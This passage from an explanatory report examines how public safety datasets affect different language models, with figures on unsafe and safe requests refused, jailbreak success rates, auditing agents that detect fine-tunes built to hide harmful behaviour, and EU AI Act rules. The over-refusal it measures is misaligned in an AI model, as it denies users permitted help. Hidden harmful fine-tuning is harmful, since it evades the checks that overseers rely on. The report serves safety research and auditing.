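The full dataset made all three models refuse far more unsafe requests, with an increase of about 43 points in Pythia and 61 in GPT-2 and OPT. Pythia also refused fewer safe requests. It scored about 0.85 on d′, which measures how well a model separates safe requests from unsafe ones, compared with 0.70 for GPT-2 and 0.96 for OPT. GPT-2's higher refusal rate therefore came from a stronger general tendency to refuse, not from a better ability to distinguish unsafe requests.

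Some of these refusals may not be real, because the researchers identified them by phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model apologises for not understanding. The dataset contains many such apologies. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness part.

Editing the dataset also affected the models differently. Removing conversations whose prompts mentioned identity groups, such as religions or ethnicities, lowered refusals of safe requests by 10.6 points in GPT-2 and 4.5 in OPT. In Pythia, these refusals rose by 1.2 points, too little to treat as a reversal.

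### BeaverTails and the Phi models

BeaverTails contains answers written by Alpaca-7B, and Ji and colleagues first demonstrated its use in content moderation and reinforcement learning. *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a sibling dataset by Ji, Hong and colleagues, uses answers from Llama-family models. PKU-Alignment, the group behind both, describes *PKU-SafeRLHF* on Hugging Face as a preference dataset "for llama family models", and the page lists about 157,000 downloads. Few dataset descriptions mention an intended model family. *Data for: Evol-Preference* (2025), a newer extension of BeaverTails, recommends using 70% of its records for SFT and 30% for DPO when training large language models in general.

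Microsoft used both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails to train Phi-3, a family of small open-weight models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) says the company modified the public data, for example by having GPT-4 rewrite answers. It also added private datasets to address weaknesses found by its red team, a group that attacks a model to find its faults. After several rounds of training and testing, the models gave on average 75% fewer harmful answers to the red team's prompts. This is a rare before-and-after result from a developer, but it measures the whole process, so it cannot show how much the public datasets contributed.

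The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the larger Phi-3 models went through the same process with "identical datasets" and slightly more samples. Their final refusal rates on XSTest still differed.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 7 | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 | 79.0% | 12.4% |

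After training on nearly the same data, the middle-sized model refused the most requests of both kinds. Microsoft did not publish the models' XSTest scores from before safety training, so the differences may have existed already. The repeated rounds of training and testing may also have differed between models.

Microsoft used modified versions of the two datasets again for Phi-4, a later 14-billion-parameter model. In an automated test of long conversations, attempts to bypass its safety training succeeded 7.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for Phi-3-medium. But when asked to continue harmful text, Phi-4 produced seriously harmful content 3.6% of the time, compared with 1.0% for Phi-3-medium. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) compares only finished models, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the safety data either.

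### WildJailbreak

The Allen Institute for AI and its partners created WildJailbreak because they considered existing public safety data too easy. Prompts sampled from one such dataset, HH-RLHF, averaged 1.8 jailbreak tactics, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Real attacks in two collections of chat logs averaged 5.5 and 6.9. WildJailbreak has 262,000 prompts with answers, covering direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that resemble each.

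Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, influenced which tactics went into WildJailbreak. The researchers kept only the attacks from the chat logs that drew a harmful answer from this model, then extracted tactics from them. Zhang and colleagues found that prompts a model answers unsafely are more useful for training that model than prompts it already refuses. WildJailbreak might therefore help most with models that share Tulu2-7B's weaknesses, though *WildTeaming at Scale* did not test this. In the paper's first training experiments, which mixed different amounts of WildJailbreak into Tulu 2's general instruction data, more safety data gradually improved safety without reducing general ability.

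The institute later included WildJailbreak in the training data for OLMo 2 and for Tulu 3, a set of models built on Llama 3.1. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports scores on WildJailbreak's test set after each stage of training, with higher scores meaning safer behavior.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 88.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 |

Meta's tuned versions of Llama 3.1 scored 65.6 and 59.2 at the same sizes. The training stages after SFT lowered the smaller Tulu 3 model's score by 7.9 points and the larger one's by 2.4, so the final scores understate what SFT achieved, especially in the smaller model. Measuring the effect of SFT would require scores for the base models, which the comparison does not include. The test prompts also resemble the training prompts, which probably favours Tulu 3 over Meta's models.

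WildJailbreak was still in use in October 2026. *ReSI* (2026) draws its safety prompts from WildJailbreak for every model it trains. It measures safety on familiar kinds of prompt with the dataset's own test set, and uses separate collections of attacks to test whether the improvement extends to unfamiliar ones.

### The case for reuse

Reusing a safety dataset saves a lot of work. BeaverTails contains 361,903 expert comparisons and safety labels for 333,963 question-answer pairs, far more than most people adapting a model could collect. They may also need only a small part of the dataset, since Fang and colleagues found that self-generated safety records preserved a model's safety when they made up 10% of the training data.

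Even a flawed dataset can provide some protection for a model with almost no safety training. Microsoft's Phi-2 refused only 1.5% of the unsafe XSTest requests, and a Mistral 7B model refused 4%. After fine-tuning on HH-RLHF, three base models with similarly low rates refused between 44% and 63%, although they also refused many requests unnecessarily. The risk of making such models less safe is also smaller than for a well-aligned model, because they refuse few unsafe requests to begin with.

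Public datasets also make research easier to check. If every developer used private data, nobody could tell whether two models differed because of their safety data or their earlier training. Outsiders found the problems with HH-RLHF because they could read the dataset and train on it.

Developers can edit a dataset and still get these benefits, as Microsoft did. They could instead have the model write its own safety data, as in the GR-SAP experiment. But a base model that rarely refuses may not be able to write good refusals, which strengthens the case for a public dataset.

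## Whether each model needs its own safety audit

A developer who applies a public safety dataset to a new model must decide what to check before releasing the model. A safety audit can range from an hour-long automated test to weeks of work by outside experts. It can examine the dataset, the alignment recipe or the finished model.

### Datasets, recipes and models

People audit a dataset by reading its records and checking the labels, as Chehbouni and colleagues did with HH-RLHF. One careful audit is useful to everyone who uses the data, but it cannot show how a particular model will respond. In the GR-SAP experiment, someone who read both public datasets would probably have worried about BeaverTails and approved Aegis, yet Aegis made OLMo2 slightly less safe.

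Researchers audit a training recipe by repeating it with different random seeds, preferably on several starting models, and measuring how safety changes. The GR-SAP experiment comes close to this. Such an audit shows what the recipe usually does, so applying the result to a model outside the experiment is an extrapolation.

Testers audit one finished set of parameters, the same set that people will use, so variation between training runs does not matter. If the developer retrains the model, even with the same recipe, the audit result may no longer hold.

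### The argument for auditing every model

The argument for auditing each model separately is that a dataset's effect can reverse from one model to another, nobody can reliably predict when it will, and a test is less of a burden than the harm it prevents.

The GR-SAP results support the first premise, although in the clearest reversal, Aegis harmed one model only slightly. The second premise is mostly right, because none of perplexity, model size and model family reliably predicts whether a safety dataset will help or harm a new model. The starting model's harmful score is more promising, but to use it a developer would need to know the level of safety that the dataset tends to move models towards. So far the only way to estimate that level is to train several models on the dataset.

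The third premise depends on who uses the model. A test is worth its cost C when

q · d · H > C

where q is the chance that training made the model less safe, d is the chance that the test detects this, and H is the cost of the harm from releasing the model anyway. Suppose a test costs $100 and detects 80% of harmful changes. If one model in ten becomes less safe, the test pays for itself when H is above $1,250. If only one in a hundred does, H must be above $12,500.

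Small developers can object that H is often tiny for them. With an increase like the one Aegis caused in OLMo2, a model that receives 100,000 harmful requests a year would give about 1,600 more unsafe answers, but a model that receives 100 a year would give only one or two more. Requiring the same audit of both would mostly burden developers whose models have few users.

Another objection is that models in the same family resemble each other, which lowers q for every model after the first. However, the resemblance that Harada and colleagues found was not in safety. Fine-tuning on SafeChain made the smallest Qwen3 model slightly safer but the larger ones less safe, so a developer who tested only the smallest would have missed the harm.

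Some effects are also common to many model families. Nguyen and colleagues' safety data helped all three of their base models resist attacks. This is good evidence that a safety dataset usually helps a base model with little safety to lose, but weaker evidence that it helps a model another developer has already tuned carefully.

### How many prompts a test needs

Safety tests are noisy, so an audit that is too small can miss a real change or report one that did not happen. Take the harmful scores of OLMo2 without and with Aegis, 0.95% and 2.53%. To distinguish two rates p₁ and p₂, each version of the model must answer about

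n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent prompts. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the versions are equally safe, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0341 / 0.00025, or about 1,100 prompts per version.

| Harmful scores to distinguish | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 0.95% and 14.01% (OLMo2 with BeaverTails) | 60 |
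| 0.95% and 2.53% (OLMo2 with Aegis) | 1,100 |
| 0.095% and 0.253% | 10,900 |
| 0.0095% and 0.0253% | 109,000 |

The first figure is rough because the formula works poorly when a test produces only a few unsafe answers. The last two rows show that detecting the same relative increase in a harm one-tenth as common takes about ten times as many prompts. Even if a model gives no unsafe answers, a tester needs about 30,000 prompts to be 95% confident that the true rate on such prompts is below 1 in 10,000.

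Many common test sets are too small to detect such effects reliably. A test using the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench would detect the effect of Aegis on OLMo2 only about 43% of the time. Giving both versions of the model the same prompts can help, because the tester can then look only at the prompts on which their answers differ. In the best case, where the less safe version fails every prompt that the safer one fails, about 500 prompts are enough.

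Using similar prompts increases the number of prompts a test needs. If a test set contains ten rewordings of each request, and results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.3, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, to about 4,000.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all the noise. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the same checkpoints twice at temperature 0 with the same recorded settings. One fine-tuned model's harmful score was 3.0 points above the original model's in one test and 5.5 points below it in the other. The researchers then switched to sampling eight answers per prompt.

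False alarms also accumulate across models. A developer who tests 20 unchanged models at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one. Retesting any flagged model on new prompts would remove most false alarms.

Noise is therefore a better reason to run larger tests than to skip them. Comparing two versions takes 2,200 answers, far fewer than the number of training examples in each GR-SAP run.

### Later training stages and thinking modes

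A test can also mislead if it examines a different version of the model from the one people use. Latif and colleagues tested 12 published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all from the same base model. One branch leads to Instruct, an ordinary assistant, and another to Think, which reasons at length before answering. The table gives harmfulness scores for the final answers, excluding the reasoning.

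| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

On AILuminate, a set of 1,200 prompts, the Instruct model's harmful score doubled between SFT and the final release, so a developer who tested only the SFT checkpoint would have badly underestimated it. The change on SORRY-Bench was within the noise. DPO raised the score in both branches, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. The branches used different data, so the gap between Instruct and Think is not evidence that reasoning itself makes a model less safe.

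Other checkpoints went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Their scores on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction following to 55.7% after training on general tasks. Two models with the same base can therefore differ more in safety than many models with different bases.

A model's safety can change even when its parameters stay the same. Users can switch Qwen3's reasoning on or off, and Latif and colleagues compared the two modes.

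| Qwen3 model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 |

The increase was statistically significant in the three smaller models but not quite in the largest (p = 0.0535). When Latif and colleagues also counted unsafe content in the reasoning, the increases grew to between 5.2 and 13.4 points. Some of that growth is automatic, because the reasoning is a second text that a judge can find unsafe. Unsafe reasoning still matters for open-weight models, since users can usually read it.

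Wording and missing answers can also distort the results. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original SORRY-Bench requests, but with 91.5% when Latif and colleagues reworded them in the most effective of 20 ways. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave no final answer to about 36% of the AILuminate prompts. Its harmful score was 18.3% among the answers it gave, and counting missing answers as safe would have lowered this to 11.7%.

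A developer may be able to repair a model that fails its safety audit. Latif and colleagues lowered VibeThinker-3B's harmful score from 15.4% to 9.9% with a method that used only 30 training prompts. However, the method also needed 90,000 generated answers and a large model to grade them, and they tested it on only one model with one seed.

### Agents that audit fine-tuning

Language models can do some of the auditing. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to a fine-tuning dataset and to the model before and after training, then had it investigate and rate the risk from 0 to 10. The paper tested this agent on eight fine-tunes designed to hide harmful behaviour and five harmless ones, auditing each 20 times. All 13 started from OpenAI models that already had safety training.

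The table shows how many audits of harmful fine-tunes raised an alarm when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless ones.

| What the agent could use | Detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 1.4% |
| A standard safety benchmark | 19.4% |
| The dataset | 23.1% |
| All three | 35.6% |
| The dataset, questions, a benchmark it could adapt, data summaries and code | 56.2% |

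The dataset helped the agent decide what to ask the model, and the agent used the answers to check its suspicions. This supports examining the dataset and the model together. The exact figures could shift with a single false alarm, because a 1% false-alarm rate means one alarm in 100 audits, and those audits covered only five harmless fine-tunes. With no false alarms allowed, the last combination had a detection rate of only 6.2%.

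Some of the false alarms would be useful to someone checking for accidental damage. The Alpaca dataset counted as harmless, but an agent found that training on it had led a model to comply with a harmful request that the original model refused. Accidental damage should also be easier to find than deliberate damage, because nobody has tried to hide it from standard tests.

A basic audit, which used only the dataset and questions to the models, took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tune. It detected 20.3% of the harmful fine-tunes. Having another agent review ten such audits raised detection to 50.7%, but at about $1 per audit, this would cost at least $10.

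Even the best combination would leave people with much to check. If 100 of 10,000 fine-tunes were harmful, it would flag about 56 of them and 99 harmless ones, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most advanced general-purpose models. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how companies can do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test such models.

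The chapter allows lighter treatment for a "similarly safe or safer model". The company first needs a safe reference model, which must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have passed a full risk assessment. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model then qualifies, for one systemic risk at a time, if it meets three conditions:

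1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference in features such as architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safety measures could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and the company has no other reason to expect one.

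A company that relies on this provision does not have to hire independent evaluators before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly update. It must still assess the model's risks before release and justify its use of the provision to the EU's AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out everything it had skipped.

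These conditions don't exclude a model with a different base, but using the same recipe is not enough to qualify. The benchmark condition requires tests of the new model itself, but these seem to be mainly for dangerous capabilities, so a less capable model could pass even if the safety data had made it refuse less often. The condition on known differences would have to exclude such a model. A company that knows its safety data can affect base models differently would find it hard to claim, without testing refusals, that a new base makes no difference.

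The chapter also calls for lighter tests at chosen points, such as stages of development or changes in the computing power a model uses to answer. Companies must update their safety report when further training or more computing power materially changes what a model can do or tends to do. The Olmo 3 and Qwen3 results support both requirements.

People who fine-tune someone else's model rarely take on these duties. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats them as the provider of a new model only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, this means using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If nobody can estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

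Safety fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. For Olmo 3, which was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, a third of the computing power corresponds to about 2 trillion tokens. A safety dataset with 10,000 records of 500 tokens each has 5 million, about 400,000 times fewer. The Commission reasonably expects a modification above the threshold to change a model significantly, but the GR-SAP results show that far smaller modifications can also change a model's safety.

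Someone who crosses the threshold usually has to document only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one counts as having it too, and the full safety duties apply. Different rules cover the original developer. Anything that developer builds on the same large pretraining run legally remains the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. A new pretraining run would therefore presumably count as a new model, even if the safety recipe stayed the same.

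The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's powers to demand access to models, require safety measures and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes amendments to the Act that took effect a few days earlier. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models, as the law firm WSGR explains. Models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

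The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only if those fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, so it could hardly test every model itself (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter warning that the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about their own models.

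*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the safety chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers". The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Training a model like the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 takes about a fortieth of that, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The Code is also voluntary, and the Commission's list of signatories includes neither Meta nor Alibaba, which develop Llama and Qwen. Most of the models and fine-tunes in the experiments on safety datasets therefore fall outside these rules.

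### Three ways to decide what to audit

Full audits make most sense for the most capable and widely used models, where even a small rise in unsafe answers affects many people. Fully auditing every model is the only policy that would catch a reversal within a family, as with SafeChain, or a loss of safety after SFT, as in Olmo 3. But Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, which would be disproportionate for a hobbyist's fine-tune of a 1-billion-parameter model.

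Auditing only when the base model changes suits a developer who often releases small updates. If the base model and the training recipe stay the same, the last audit is good evidence about the next release, and the developer can spend its audit budget where uncertainty is greatest. But safety can change a great deal even when the base model stays the same, so later training stages, new safety data and new reasoning modes would have to trigger an audit too.

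Auditing only one model per family makes the most sense when money is short and the models are nearly alike. With a total of 11,000 prompts, a developer could test ten related models on 1,100 prompts each or one model on all of them. The single large test could detect a harm about ten times as rare as each smaller test could. Its findings would apply to all ten models if they respond alike, but if they don't, the developer would be releasing the other nine effectively untested.

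Given what each of these policies costs, a combination makes the most sense. Testing a model on about 1,100 prompts in each mode that people will use adds modestly to the cost of fine-tuning, and is enough to detect reversals as small as the one in OLMo2. Developers could run that test on the final version of every model they expect many people to use, and save expert audits for new base models, major changes to the recipe and models that fail the test.
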